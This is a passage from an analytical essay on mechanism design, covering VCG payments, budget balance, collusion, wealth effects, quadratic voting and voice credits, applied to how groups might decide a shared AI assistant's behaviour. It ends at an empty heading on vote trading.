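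The group could also burn the surplus or send it to an outsider such as a charity. Both options preserve full truthfulness, provided that no party cares how much the charity gets, but the three departments would lose half the value of their decision either way. In a very large group, an equal refund may be good enough, because each party gets back such a small fraction of any increase in the pot that it has little reason to inflate the pot. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet cite earlier work by Green, Elon Kohlberg and Laffont in which each person's best report approaches the truth as the number of people grows, assuming that everyone believes the others' stakes are independent draws from a bell curve. The surplus is therefore the biggest problem for small groups of independent organisations, such as the hospitals.

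### When parties can refuse to take part

These schemes assume that a party can't hold on to what it already has. Suppose the legal and sales departments already share a frank assistant, and either can veto a change. If its stake is $50, sales can expect an average of $35 under the expected-externality mechanism: half the time it gets a cautious assistant and $30, and half the time it keeps the frank one and pays $10. It would rather keep the $50 it has. Sales would also refuse if its stake were $30. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, the mechanism is feasible only if participation is mandatory.

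In this small example, a fixed price of $50 would solve the problem. Legal would buy the change if its stake were $60 and decline if it were $20, and sales would accept the money either way. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's stake could fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, no rule is voluntary, balanced and always efficient. This holds even if the rule only has to make honesty the best choice on average.

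Balancing the budget is difficult because both sides need a reason to report honestly. Suppose legal would gain $60 from the change and sales would lose $50. If legal's price depended on its own report, it would be tempted to understate its gain, so the rule charges it $50, the loss sales reports. Sales would likewise be tempted to overstate its loss, so the rule offers it $60, the gain legal reports. That leaves a $10 shortfall, which someone else must cover.

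Large groups make voluntary funding harder. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every party must agree to a project, the chance of funding it can fall to zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows that the group as a whole would benefit. Suppose a change costs $15 per party, and each party values it at $10 or $30 with equal odds. In a group of thousands, the change is almost certainly worth making. But a party that values it at $30 knows that its report will hardly affect the decision, so it claims $10, and the organiser can't collect much more than $10 from anyone, which is too little to cover the cost. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may partly explain why French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to drain marshes and enclose fields. This is plausible, though the villages differed in other ways too.

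Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies less strongly to the cost of training a model, because that cost is largely fixed and the cost per party falls as more parties join. It applies more strongly if everyone who likes the model as it is must be compensated for a change, because the total compensation grows with the number of users. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) consider a choice between the status quo and one alternative when nobody can be made worse off. Among truthful rules that run no deficit and treat everyone alike, unanimity is the only one that no other such rule improves on, so payments would add nothing to a simple right of veto.

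### When the provider keeps the money

In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the groups pay the company that trains the model, so the transfers among the groups no longer have to sum to zero. Since no charge is negative, the company never has to pay anybody and has no budget problem. The groups, however, lose the money they pay unless competition or a contract forces the company to lower its other prices.

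The provider also acquires an interest in disagreement. Keep departments 2 and 3 as they were, and let department 1's stake in caution vary:

| Department 1's stake | Best total value | Provider collects | Departments keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| $50 | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| $60 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| $70 | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| $80 | $80 | $80 | $0 |

The value of the decision never changes, but the provider's receipts rise from zero to that full value as the two sides become evenly matched. A provider that wanted revenue could put the most divisive questions up for decision and leave out those on which its customers agree. After seeing the honest reports, it could also add a fictitious department that claims a $19 stake in caution. Frank would still win, by $80 to $79, but the receipts would jump from $40 to $78. The proof that honesty is the best strategy applies to the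 parties and assumes the provider behaves well. Sun and colleagues model a provider that wants to meet its training objective, and they don't consider its interest in revenue.

Because receipts depend on disagreement, they also bear no relation to costs. If training costs the provider $50, the $40 from the three departments doesn't cover it, and if all three had wanted the frank style, the provider would have collected nothing. A fixed fee of $20 per department wouldn't change anyone's incentive to report honestly, but department 1 places no value on the frank assistant and would leave rather than pay if it could. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for common forms of preference training. If the rule must be truthful and no group may ever lose by taking part, for each group there are situations in which the provider can charge barely more than the VCG amount, whatever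 that group reports.

A firm that owns both the model and the departments can impose the fee. An outside provider could instead recover its costs through an ordinary subscription and give the VCG payments it collects to a third party. It would then no longer profit from disagreement, though participants with little at stake might still decline to subscribe.

### Collusion and other practical objections

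When money leaves the group, its members have a reason to conspire. All three departments could agree in advance to report that they want the frank style. Nobody would pay, and departments 2 and 3 could share the $40 saved with department 1. Laffont and Maskin proved that, for smoothly varying preferences, a truthful and welfare-maximising rule is safe from a conspiracy of all the parties if and only if it balances its budget. Balance doesn't protect against smaller conspiracies. Under the same conditions as their result for two parties, no such rule can prevent even one particular pair from gaining by conspiring.

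A large population also offers some protection against conspiracies. Laffont and Maskin cite work by Green and Laffont showing that in a large population, a small conspiracy has little chance of a large gain per member, so it may not be worth organising. Large conspiracies face their own free-rider problem. Neither argument offers much reassurance when the participants are a handful of hospitals whose managers already know one another.

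A single party can also manipulate the result by registering under more than one name. If department 1 registered twice and reported $81 for caution under each name, cautious would win by $162 to $80. Removing either name would leave cautious ahead by $81 to $80, so neither would owe anything. Department 1 would get its $60 for free, and the other two would lose $80. A firm knows how many departments it has, but the operator of a public assistant would have to verify every bidder's identity to prevent this.

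In their 2006 critique of VCG auctions, the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom included collusion, false identities, and revenue that can be very low and can fall when another bidder joins. Revenue can also fall this way in the three-department example. If a fourth department joins with a $60 stake in frankness, frank wins by $140 to $60, no single department is decisive, and total payments fall from $40 to zero. A provider that relied on these payments might prefer to keep some customers out of the decision.

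In 2007 the operations researcher Michael Rothkopf listed thirteen reasons why VCG isn't practical. Two apply directly to a shared model. Parties may not trust whoever runs the process to apply the rule honestly, and they may be unwilling to reveal what an outcome is worth to them. A hospital that tells its AI provider that a cautious model is worth $10 million a year has also told the provider how much it might pay when the contract is renewed.

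## What changes when a dollar is worth less to the rich

The case for VCG payments depends on quasi-linear utility, a formula that combines three assumptions: a party's wealth doesn't affect what it would pay for an outcome, no party runs into a limit on what it can spend, and a dollar brings everyone the same amount of well-being.

Each of these assumptions can fail without the others. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, point out that a designer can let the value of a dollar differ between people and keep the rest of the formula. Each party's best report still doesn't depend on what the others do, but the outcome favours the rich. Spending limits and changes in wealth can also undermine the honesty result.

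### How wealth multiplies a report

Write mᵢ for party i's marginal utility of money, the well-being that one more dollar brings it. If vᵢ(c) is in units of well-being and the payment pᵢ is in dollars, the party's payoff under the VCG rule is

vᵢ(c) − mᵢ × pᵢ = mᵢ × [vᵢ(c)/mᵢ − pᵢ]

Multiplying a payoff by a fixed positive number doesn't affect which report is best, so party i can ignore the mᵢ outside the bracket. The bracket is the payoff of an ordinary quasi-linear party whose value is vᵢ/mᵢ. The earlier proof covers that party, so i's best report is vᵢ/mᵢ, whatever the others do. *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Cole and colleagues, 2020) uses the same step for every rule that is truthful under quasi-linear utility, including rules for choosing a public project that affects everyone.

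The rule therefore picks the outcome with the highest sum of vᵢ/mᵢ, which is the parties' total willingness to pay. For the same stake, a party with an m of 0.1 counts ten times as much as a party with an m of 1, and a party with an m of 2 counts half as much.

Suppose a wealthy party would get 20 units of well-being from a cautious assistant, and a dollar is worth 0.1 units to it. Two poorer parties would get 50 and 30 units from a frank assistant, and a dollar is worth 1 unit to each of them. The wealthy party reports a value of $200, and the others report $50 and $30. The cautious assistant wins by $200 to $80, although it produces 20 units of well-being and the frank one would have produced 80. The wealthy party pays $80, which is worth 8 units to it, so it ends up 12 units better off.

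Nobody has lied, since $200 is the most the wealthy party would pay. The provider has learned the parties' willingness to pay, but those figures don't measure well-being, and the provider can't work out well-being from them. A party with a stake of 200 units and an m of 1 would also report $200, and would behave identically under any rule based on reports and payments.

The same thing happens when the reports are reward models. Sun and colleagues normalise each group's reward model, for instance by making its favourite answer score 1, so a group can't just multiply its scores by ten. But each group also reports how many members it has, and the training rule multiplies its scores by that number. A group of 300 with an m of 0.1 would do best to report its reward model honestly and claim 3,000 members. A poorer group of 300 with an m of 2 would claim only 150. In their tests, the payments made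 it unprofitable for a group to overstate its size, but the calculation assumed that a dollar was worth the same to both groups.

Sun and colleagues publicly cap the size a group can claim. If the cap were 1,000, the wealthy group would claim 1,000 and could then widen the range of its scores. Suppose its true scores run from 0.5 to 1. Spreading them proportionally from 0 to 1 would double its influence on the model.

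A provider could check headcounts, since the size of a hospital's staff is easier to verify than the strength of its wishes. Wealth would then buy much less influence, because scores cannot exceed 1. But this cap would also limit groups that have good reason to care a great deal. A hospital facing a $10 million lawsuit would have the same top score as one with a mild preference, even though the main reason for charging parties was to let them express such differences.

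### An example with logarithmic utility

A common way to represent the falling value of money is to let well-being rise with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Someone with wealth W who gets s units of well-being from an outcome would pay at most the p that solves

ln(W) − ln(W − p) = s, which gives p = W × (1 − e⁻ˢ)

For a stake of 0.01 units, the most they would pay is about 0.995% of their wealth.

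| Stake in the outcome | Most that someone with $10,000 would pay | Most that someone with $1 million would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 units | $0.10 | $10 |
| 0.01 units | $99.50 | $9,950 |
| 1 unit | $6,321 | $632,121 |

In every row, the millionaire counts as much as a hundred people with $10,000 each. Suppose one millionaire wants a cautious assistant, 50 people with $10,000 each want a frank one, and everyone has a stake of 0.01 units. The reports total $9,950 for cautious and $4,975 for frank, so cautious wins. The millionaire gains 0.01 units, and the other 50 people lose a total of 0.5.

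The poorer person's wealth also limits what they can report. Nobody can pay more than they own, so someone with $10,000 can never report more than $10,000, however much the outcome matters to them. A millionaire would pay that much for an outcome worth only slightly more than 0.01 units to them.

A defender of quasi-linear utility can reply that the stakes in most decisions are small. If a payment hardly changes a person's wealth, it hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to them. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour use this argument to treat each person's exchange rate between money and well-being as constant, and the table supports it for small stakes. With a stake of 0.01 units, the person with $10,000 would pay $99.50 to get the outcome and would want $100.50 to give it up. These amounts differ by only about 1%, so the formula is nearly right. With a stake of 1 unit, the amounts are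 $6,321 and $17,183. The value of an outcome therefore depends on whether a party already has it, a gap that Huesmann and Wambach (2025) discuss in *When Money Shouldn’t Buy*.

But small stakes don't bring different people's exchange rates closer together. In the table's first row, the amounts are trivial and the millionaire still counts a hundred times as much. Small stakes therefore preserve the incentive to report honestly but don't reduce the tilt towards the rich. The assumption that stakes are small also fits a payment for a single chatbot answer better than a one-time payment during training, which may be large for a small hospital.

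### Spending limits and the loss of truthfulness

Suppose the three departments again have stakes of $60 in caution and $50 and $30 in frankness. If each reports its full stake, the frank assistant wins and department 2 owes $30. If department 2 has only $20 to spend, it can't afford that. It still has a dominant strategy, which is to report its $20 budget instead of its $50 stake, whatever the others report. The cautious assistant then wins by $60 to $50, and the firm gets the less valuable assistant.

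With three options, a department can also be left without a dominant strategy. Suppose a department with $20 to spend values a frank style at $50, a balanced one at $40 and a cautious one at $0. As before, the other departments' reports set the prices it faces, and the rule gives it the option for which its report exceeds the price by the most. The cautious style is free in both cases below.

| Price of frank | Price of balanced | What the department wants | What its report must do |
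|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $9 | Frank (a gain of $32, against $31) | Put frank at least $9 above balanced |
| $21 | $20 | Balanced (it can't afford frank) | Put frank at most $1 above balanced |

No single report does both, so the department has to guess what the others will say.

Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, identify exactly which preferences VCG can be extended to. They call a party's preferences parallel if the extra amount it would pay for one outcome over another doesn't depend on how much it is already paying. When preferences are parallel, a version of VCG based on willingness to pay is truthful. Preferences with a constant exchange rate are parallel whatever the rate, so a wealthy party with an m of 0.1 doesn't undermine truthfulness. When there are only two options, all ordinary preferences are parallel.

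Logarithmic utility fails the test when there are three or more options. For someone with $10,000, each $100 already charged reduces the extra they would pay for a better outcome by 1%. Ma and colleagues prove that if even one preference outside the parallel class is allowed, the only truthful rule lets one party choose from a fixed price list and ignores everybody else. Their theorem assumes that parties may have any quasi-linear preferences, and that all parties except perhaps one may also have some non-parallel preference. It covers only rules that use no lottery, can select any option, never pay anybody and never leave a party worse off than getting its least favourite option for free.

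A second theorem drops the conditions about paying parties and leaving them worse off. It allows a dollar to have one of two values to a party, depending on which outcome the rule selects. For example, a dollar might be worth more to a hospital if the selected style of assistant also hurt its revenue. Dictatorship is still the only possible rule, even if the two values are arbitrarily close and the designer knows them.

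These theorems are about exact truthfulness and don't measure how much a party gains by lying. When preferences are only 1% away from parallel, the gain may be too small to be worth working out. Babaioff and colleagues find that parties who value each remaining dollar more as they spend still have a simple best response, provided that the rule can use lotteries and parties care only about their average spending. Each party reports its true values, all multiplied by the same factor, which is one divided by the value it places on the last dollar it spends. That factor depends on how much the party ends up paying, and therefore on the others' reports.

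It also helps if the designer knows the budgets. Babaioff and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when budgets are private, an auction can't in general guarantee that no mutually beneficial trades remain. Some auctions can guarantee this when budgets are public. A firm knows its departments' budgets, but a provider usually has to rely on what customers say they can afford.

### Whether willingness to pay measures welfare

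In the example with one wealthy and two poorer parties, the change from frank to cautious was worth $200 to the winner and cost the losers $80. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The wealthy party could have paid the other two $50 and $30, leaving nobody worse off than under frank. But the test doesn't require that payment, and under the VCG rule the $80 goes to the provider, which can't simply pass it on to the losers without disturbing the incentives.

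In the 1970s the legal scholar Richard Posner defended maximising total willingness to pay as a goal for the law, and called it wealth maximisation. Critics, including the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, objected that this standard favours people who are already rich. Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, describes how widely the standard has spread through cost-benefit analysis and judge-made law. Its supporters argue that efficient policies enlarge the economy and so eventually benefit everyone. This argument is more plausible when different people win on different occasions, but in a series of decisions about one shared model, the same wealthy party could win nearly every time.

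Babaioff and colleagues offer a more technical defence. They argue that because two parties with very different stakes can behave identically, it makes no sense to add up well-being across parties, and a platform that deals with people through payments should add up willingness to pay instead. This is a good reason to doubt that a provider can measure well-being from bids, but the provider may still know something about it from other information. Most people would guess that $100 matters more to someone with $10,000 than to a millionaire, and they would base that guess on wealth, which the bids don't reveal.

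Adding up dollars still involves comparing people. Maximising total willingness to pay is the same as maximising total well-being with each party weighted by 1/m, where m is the well-being that party gains from an extra dollar. Under logarithmic utility, each person's weight is proportional to their wealth. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour make a similar point about economic models in general. Many outcomes are efficient in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and treating everyone's dollar as equal commits the designer to the one that the Kaldor–Hicks test selects.

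The alternative is to use distributional weights, which state how much society values giving each person another dollar and would usually be higher for the poor. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) adds that low willingness to pay often accompanies health problems or unemployment as well as low wealth. A person who asks a free assistant about a diagnosis because they can't afford a doctor may have a lot at stake in how cautious the assistant is, but almost no money to bid for influence over it.

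### Leaving redistribution to taxes or refunds

Economists have a standard reply to all this. The government should redistribute income through taxes, and everyone else should let prices do their work. A classic theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz supports this reply when people differ only in how much they can earn. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, ask what happens when people also differ in what they want to buy. They find that an income tax is still sufficient under three conditions:

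- People's tastes don't affect how much an extra dollar of income is worth to them.
- Society's concern for a person depends on their earning ability and not on their tastes.
- Tastes and earning ability are statistically unrelated.

If any of these fails, intervening in the market for a good can improve on the tax alone. Their example is healthcare, where demand depends on need as well as income. Subsidising small amounts helps poor people with high medical needs and little money left for anything else. An income tax can't single those people out.

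The results concern goods that people buy for themselves, and the tax argument has a further gap when the decision is shared. Better taxes could compensate the poor person with money, but a wealthy party would still decide how the model behaves, and whether money makes up for lost influence is a moral question. The argument also needs a government that sets such taxes. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) aims to maximise dollar value and explicitly assumes that society has already achieved a fair distribution in some other way, such as by giving everyone equal resources at the start. A provider can't equalise people's money, but it can give them equal budgets of voting points.

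The provider could also return what it collects. In the case of the millionaire and the 50 poorer users, the millionaire pays $4,975. If the provider divided this equally among all 51, each would get $97.55. The 50 losers would each need $100.50 to be fully compensated, so the refund would leave them only about $3 worse off than before. But equal refunds weaken the incentive to report honestly, as they did for the three departments. Each loser would also get less if the provider had to share the money with thousands of users who didn't care about the decision.

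### Weighting reports by wealth

A provider that knows each party's m can correct for it directly. Ma and colleagues give the general form of the rule, in which the provider multiplies party i's report by a weight kᵢ and divides its charge by the same weight:

pᵢ = (1/kᵢ) × (the others' weighted loss from i's participation)

Setting kᵢ equal to mᵢ converts willingness to pay back into well-being. In the earlier example, the wealthy party's $200 then counts for 20, and frank wins by 80 to 20. If the wealthy party's stake were 100 units of well-being, it would report $1,000, win by 100 to 80, and owe 80/0.1 = $800. That payment would reduce its well-being by 80 units, exactly the amount the other two lose. Under the unweighted rule it would have paid only $80. Reporting honestly remains each party's best strategy because no party can affect its own weight.

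Finding out the weights is difficult. A provider can't just ask parties for them because, as Dworczak explains in *Inequality and Market Design*, a party's weight doesn't affect what the party itself wants. Everybody would therefore give whatever answer brought the best treatment, which here means claiming to be poor. The provider would have to use tax records, company accounts or other evidence, and a rich party would have reason to hide assets or to pay a poorer one to report on its behalf.

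Even with perfect records of wealth, someone would still have to set the weights by deciding how fast the value of a dollar falls as wealth rises. Under logarithmic utility, a millionaire's dollar should count for a hundredth of a dollar from someone with $10,000. If the value of a dollar fell with the square of wealth, it should count for a ten-thousandth. Either choice gives the same result as a vote in the case of the millionaire and the 50 others, but the choice could change the outcome in closer cases.

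### When a free rule does better than a price

Economists have also asked when a designer who can't fix inequality should stop relying on prices. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, compares selling a scarce good with crude rationing. Rationing is better at getting the good to the people who need it most when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal, and prices are better in the opposite cases.

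The same reasoning applies to choosing between VCG and a majority vote. The millionaire and the 50 others all had the same stake but very different wealth, and a vote would have picked the better outcome. Suppose the millionaire is replaced by someone who has $10,000 like everybody else and a stake of 1 unit in caution. A vote picks frank by 50 to 1, which produces 0.5 units and forgoes 1. Under VCG, that person reports $6,321 and the others together report $4,975, so caution, the better outcome, wins.

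Dworczak gives a more precise rule for goods that some people get and others don't. In a simple version of the model, the seller returns all revenue to everyone equally, and people's willingness to pay is spread evenly over a range. A single price is then best unless some group of people with the same willingness to pay has an average distributional weight more than twice the overall average. In that case, it can be better to also offer a lower price for only a chance of getting the good. People who want the good badly and can afford it pay the full price, and the others enter the lottery.

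Prices can pass the factor-of-two test even when a dollar is worth far more to some people than to others. In the group of one millionaire and 50 poor people, a poor person's dollar is worth a hundred times the millionaire's but only 1.02 times the average, because almost everyone is poor. Prices pass there because the equal refund sends most of the revenue to poor people, so a provider that kept the revenue couldn't rely on this result.

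A lottery at a lower price also has no exact counterpart in a shared model, where everybody gets the same behaviour whether they paid or not. The nearest equivalent might be to settle some questions by payment and others, picked at random, by a free vote. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) considers planners who can't freely hand out cash and whose customers can also buy privately. Providers are in a similar position when a rich customer can pay for its own model.

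Huesmann and Wambach instead want the allocation to be independent of wealth, and they ask whether that requires banning payments. The logarithmic example illustrates their argument. Suppose every stake is either 0.01 units or 1 unit, and everyone has between $10,000 and $20,000. People with the small stake would pay at most $199, and people with the large one would pay at least $6,321. At a price of $1,000, therefore, everyone with the large stake pays and no one with the small stake does, regardless of wealth. But if the richest person has more than about $635,000, some people with small stakes would pay more than some people with large ones, so no price separates the two groups. If stakes can also take every value in between, no price makes the allocation independent of wealth, because wealth will always decide whether people near the margin pay.

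Under high inequality, then, banning payments doesn't rule out anything that a wealth-independent rule could have achieved. Huesmann and Wambach prove this for private goods, such as school places, when each person's wealth is hidden from the designer. If the designer knows everyone's wealth, and stakes for a single good can take every value in a range, the only efficient way to keep wealth from affecting the allocation is equivalent to equalizing wealth first and then charging a price.

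### Departments, companies, hospitals and the public

For departments of one firm, the common exchange rate is a reasonable assumption. A dollar of cost to legal and a dollar of cost to sales reduce the owner's profit equally, and the owner cares about the total. The assumption fails only if departments have fixed budgets. The owner can solve this by lending department 2 the $10 it lacks, or by keeping the charges in a separate account that doesn't reduce anyone's spending money.

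A dollar is worth roughly the same to one independent company as to another, especially if both can borrow and invest freely. A company short of cash may have to give up projects that would return $3 for every dollar, and it would then report only a third of what the model is worth to it. This puts start-ups at a disadvantage to established competitors, though loans or delayed payment could reduce the problem. Adding up profits in dollars is also less troubling than adding up people's well-being in dollars. But companies' customers and employees still differ in wealth, and a company's bid includes their interests only as far as they affect its profits.

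Hospitals are a harder case because an extra dollar may buy more care in a poor district than in a rich one, so the poor hospital would underreport its patients' stakes. But a group of hospitals is small, its members publish accounts, and their patient numbers would be easy to check. Weighted VCG is a realistic remedy here if the hospitals can agree, before anyone reports, on how much more a poor hospital's dollar should count.

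For a public assistant, none of the remedies works well. Each user's stake in a decision may be small, but their exchange rates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The provider doesn't tax anyone and has users under many governments, so it can't count on income tax to correct for inequality. It also doesn't know how rich its users are. It could weight them by the average income of their country, but a rich user in a poor country would then get the cheapest influence.

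## Quadratic prices and voice credits

The idea of giving everyone an equal budget of voting points grew out of quadratic voting, a rule for selling votes at a rising price. A person who casts v votes pays v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) traces quadratic prices for collective decisions to Theodore Groves and John Ledyard, who used them in 1977 to set the level of a public good. Soon afterwards, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser explained why the price should be quadratic, in a scheme without money. In 2012 Glen Weyl proposed selling votes at quadratic prices when a group chooses between two options, and called this "quadratic vote buying".

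### Why the price is the square

A flat price per vote gives the decision to whoever cares most. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) imagine a project that would bring one person $1,000 and cost each of its opponents $50. Votes cost $1 each, and every vote shifts the chance of approval by one percentage point, so a vote is worth $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to an opponent. The supporter keeps buying and the opponents buy nothing, even if there are a hundred of them and they would lose $5,000 in total.

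With a rising price, everyone buys some votes and then stops. Suppose each vote changes the outcome with chance p, and a voter has a stake of V dollars. Buying v votes brings the voter an expected gain of

p × V × v − v²

One more vote is worth pV and costs about 2v, so the voter does best to buy v = pV/2 votes. With p = 0.1, a voter with a $20 stake buys 1 vote for $1, and a voter with a $200 stake buys 10 votes for $100. Since everyone's votes are the same multiple of their stake, the side with the larger total stake gets more votes. In the three-department example, the departments with stakes of $60, $50 and $30 buy 3, 2.5 and 1.5 votes, and the frank style wins 4 to 3.

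No other power of v makes votes proportional to stakes. If v votes cost v³, someone with 100 times the stake buys only 10 times as many votes. If they cost v to the power 1.5, that person buys 10,000 times as many. At very high powers, everyone buys about one vote, as under majority rule.

All the money can go back to the voters. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each voter's payment is split equally among the others. The three departments pay $9, $6.25 and $2.25, and all $17.50 returns to them without affecting how many votes each should buy.

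Quadratic voting therefore balances the budget, unlike VCG, but it isn't strictly truthful. The best number of votes to buy depends on p, which depends on what everyone else does. A department that thinks the result is already decided will buy fewer votes than its stake warrants.

A chance of 0.1 per vote is also far too high for a large electorate, since ten votes would turn certain defeat into certain victory. With p = 0.001, a voter with $200 at stake would buy a tenth of a vote for one cent.

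### When the result holds

The derivation assumes that everyone faces the same p. Lalley and Weyl point out that this is never exactly true, so they analyse the vote as a game in which each person's purchase is the best response to everyone else's. They prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

Their theorem covers a choice between two options. It assumes that each voter's stake is private and drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows and that has upper and lower limits. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, that nobody colludes or votes under two names, and that a near tie produces something between the two outcomes instead of a sudden switch.

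When the two sides' stakes balance on average, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes. Each person buys fewer votes as the electorate grows, but the decline is slow. With 10,000 times as many voters, each person buys about a tenth as many votes.

When one side has more at stake on average, the equilibrium can depend on the threat of a single opponent. If that side were certain to win, its supporters would buy almost no votes, and one determined opponent could buy the decision cheaply. So the supporters buy just enough votes that only an opponent with nearly the largest possible stake would find it worthwhile to outvote everyone else single-handedly. Lalley and Weyl call such opponents extremists. In an electorate of N people, the chance that one exists falls in proportion to 1/N.

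The theorem guarantees nothing for groups as small as three departments or five hospitals. Posner and Weyl explain that in a small group, someone with an unusually large stake knows that the vote is less likely to be close than the others think. Suppose department 1's stake in caution is $100, which makes caution the better choice. It would buy 5 votes at p = 0.1 and beat the others' 4, but if it estimates p at 0.07, it buys only 3.5 votes and loses.

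Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, relaxes some of the conditions, using approximations and conjectures where full proofs would be very long. He scores each voting rule from 0 (always picks the better option) to 1 (always picks the worse one). When voters don't know how stakes are distributed, supporters of the likely loser tend to expect a closer race and buy too many votes. Quadratic voting still scores no worse than 0.05 in any of his examples, while majority rule usually scores above 0.1. But in examples where stakes are spread symmetrically, majority rule makes no errors and quadratic voting makes a few.

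Errors in estimating p can do more damage. In an evenly divided electorate whose stakes follow a bell curve, majority rule scores about 0.1. By Weyl's formula, quadratic voting does just as badly if the standard deviation of voters' estimates of p is about three quarters of the average estimate. How well real voters estimate p is a question for experiments.

### What a rich voter buys

The stake V is the most that a voter would pay, so wealth multiplies votes just as it multiplied reports under VCG. A voter who would pay a hundred times as much as another buys a hundred times as many votes.

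In the earlier case, the millionaire would pay up to $9,950 for a cautious assistant, and each of the 50 people with $10,000 would pay up to $99.50 for a frank one. With p = 0.01, the millionaire buys about 50 votes for $2,475, and each of the others buys about half a vote for 25 cents. Caution, the worse outcome, wins again, by about 50 votes to 25. The refund gives each loser about $50, roughly half of what would compensate them.

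Advocates often say that the quadratic price limits the influence of wealth. Georgescu and colleagues write that it makes money less effective for people who cast more votes. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026), organisations that vote with digital tokens hope for the same effect, so that a holder with 100 times as many tokens would get only 10 times as many votes.

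That arithmetic is right if everybody spends the same share of their wealth. If each person spent 0.1%, the millionaire would get about 32 votes for $1,000, and the others would get about 3 votes each for $10. Frank would win by 158 to 32. But when people choose how much to spend, the millionaire spends 10,000 times as much as each of the others and so gets 100 times as many votes. The square root curbs the influence of wealth only when something other than the voter's own choice fixes the spending, for example when people vote with tokens that they already hold and get to keep.

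### From dollars to equal credits

In 2017, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several referendums, so that wealth would not affect the vote. Georgescu and colleagues later modeled this idea formally. The price is still quadratic, but voters pay it in voice credits, which have no other use.

If voters face only one yes-or-no question, they have no reason to save credits. A voter with 100 credits therefore casts 10 votes however little they care, and the majority wins, as it would without credits. Spending can show how much voters care only if they have something else to spend credits on.

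Suppose there are two questions, and one matters nine times as much to a voter as the other. The voter wants to maximise 9v₁ + v₂, subject to v₁² + v₂² = 100. The best ballot makes the votes proportional to the weights:

v₁ = 10 × 9/√82 ≈ 9.9 and v₂ = 10 × 1/√82 ≈ 1.1

Quadratic pricing can protect a minority. Suppose three users are deciding how cautious and how brief an assistant should be. User 1 wants caution and long answers, and cares nine times as much about caution as about length. Users 2 and 3 want frankness and short answers, and care nine times as much about length as about caution. Under majority rule, users 2 and 3 win both decisions. If each user instead has 100 credits to spend on votes at quadratic prices, caution wins by 9.9 votes to 2.2 and short answers win by 19.9 to 1.1, so each user wins the decision they care about most.

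Credits can't show how much one person has at stake compared with another. Someone with 90 units of well-being at stake in caution and 10 in length casts 9.9 votes on caution and 1.1 on length, and so does someone with stakes of 9 and 1. If two people with the smaller stakes oppose one with the larger stakes on caution, they win by 19.9 votes to 9.9, although they have only 18 units at stake against 90. If the three were equally rich, selling votes for dollars would have given the better result.

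Equal budgets also favour narrow interests over broad ones. A hospital that cares equally about caution and length casts about 7 votes on each. A campaign group that cares just as much about caution but not about length casts 10 votes on caution.

Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results for dollar voting should carry over to credits in a large society, because each person spends less as the electorate grows, so even a small budget is enough. This is unconvincing because unspent credits are worth nothing in their model. A voter who pays dollars buys few votes when little is at stake, since the money has other uses, but a voter who pays credits spends as freely with a tiny stake as with a huge one.

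An honest ballot isn't always a voter's best one either. Voters do better by moving credits towards close contests. If the less important question is nine times as likely to be decided by one vote, the voter with weights of 9 and 1 should cast about 7 votes on each. Georgescu and colleagues show that when a question has several options, a voter can gain by giving another option more votes than their favourite, for instance when the favourite has no chance of winning.

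### How many questions, and who chooses them

Adding questions makes ballots easier to compare. Suppose each voter's stake in each question is equally likely to be 1 or 9. With two questions, someone with a stake of 9 in the first casts either 7.1 or 9.9 votes on it, depending on whether their stake in the second is 9 or 1. With a hundred questions, nearly everybody with a stake of 9 in a question casts about 1.4 votes on it, give or take about 5%, because differences in their other stakes average out. But adding questions can't show that one person has ten times as much at stake as another in all of them.

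A developer could easily find a hundred questions about a model's behaviour, but choosing the questions would give it power over the answers. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, which discusses giving everyone equal points for many elections, mentions that this system could make agenda-setting more important. For example, the voter with weights of 9 and 1 starts with 9.9 votes on caution. If the developer adds a third question that matters to this voter as much as caution does, the voter would do best to cast only about 7 votes on caution. A developer that wanted a frank model could therefore add questions that mainly worry the people who want a cautious one, or leave caution off the ballot.

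Questions about a model don't all arise at once, so voters may need to save credits for later. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005, with European Union committees in mind. Members get one vote for each decision, and they can use it or keep it for a later meeting. Casella found that this usually produces better decisions than ordinary majority rule, because members save their votes for the issues they care about most. However, it doesn't in general reach the best possible result.

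Storable votes have a flat price, so two stored votes count exactly twice as much as one. A voter who has 10 stored votes and faces two equally close questions, with weights of 6 and 4, does best by putting all 10 on the first. With 100 credits and a quadratic price, the same voter casts 8.3 votes on the first and 5.5 on the second. The quadratic ballot therefore shows more about what the voter wants, but storable votes are easier to understand. A provider could combine the two by letting people save voice credits from month to month. Voters would then have to guess what questions were coming, and anyone who could see that the other side had run out of credits could choose that moment to spend their own.

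### Vote trading and collusion

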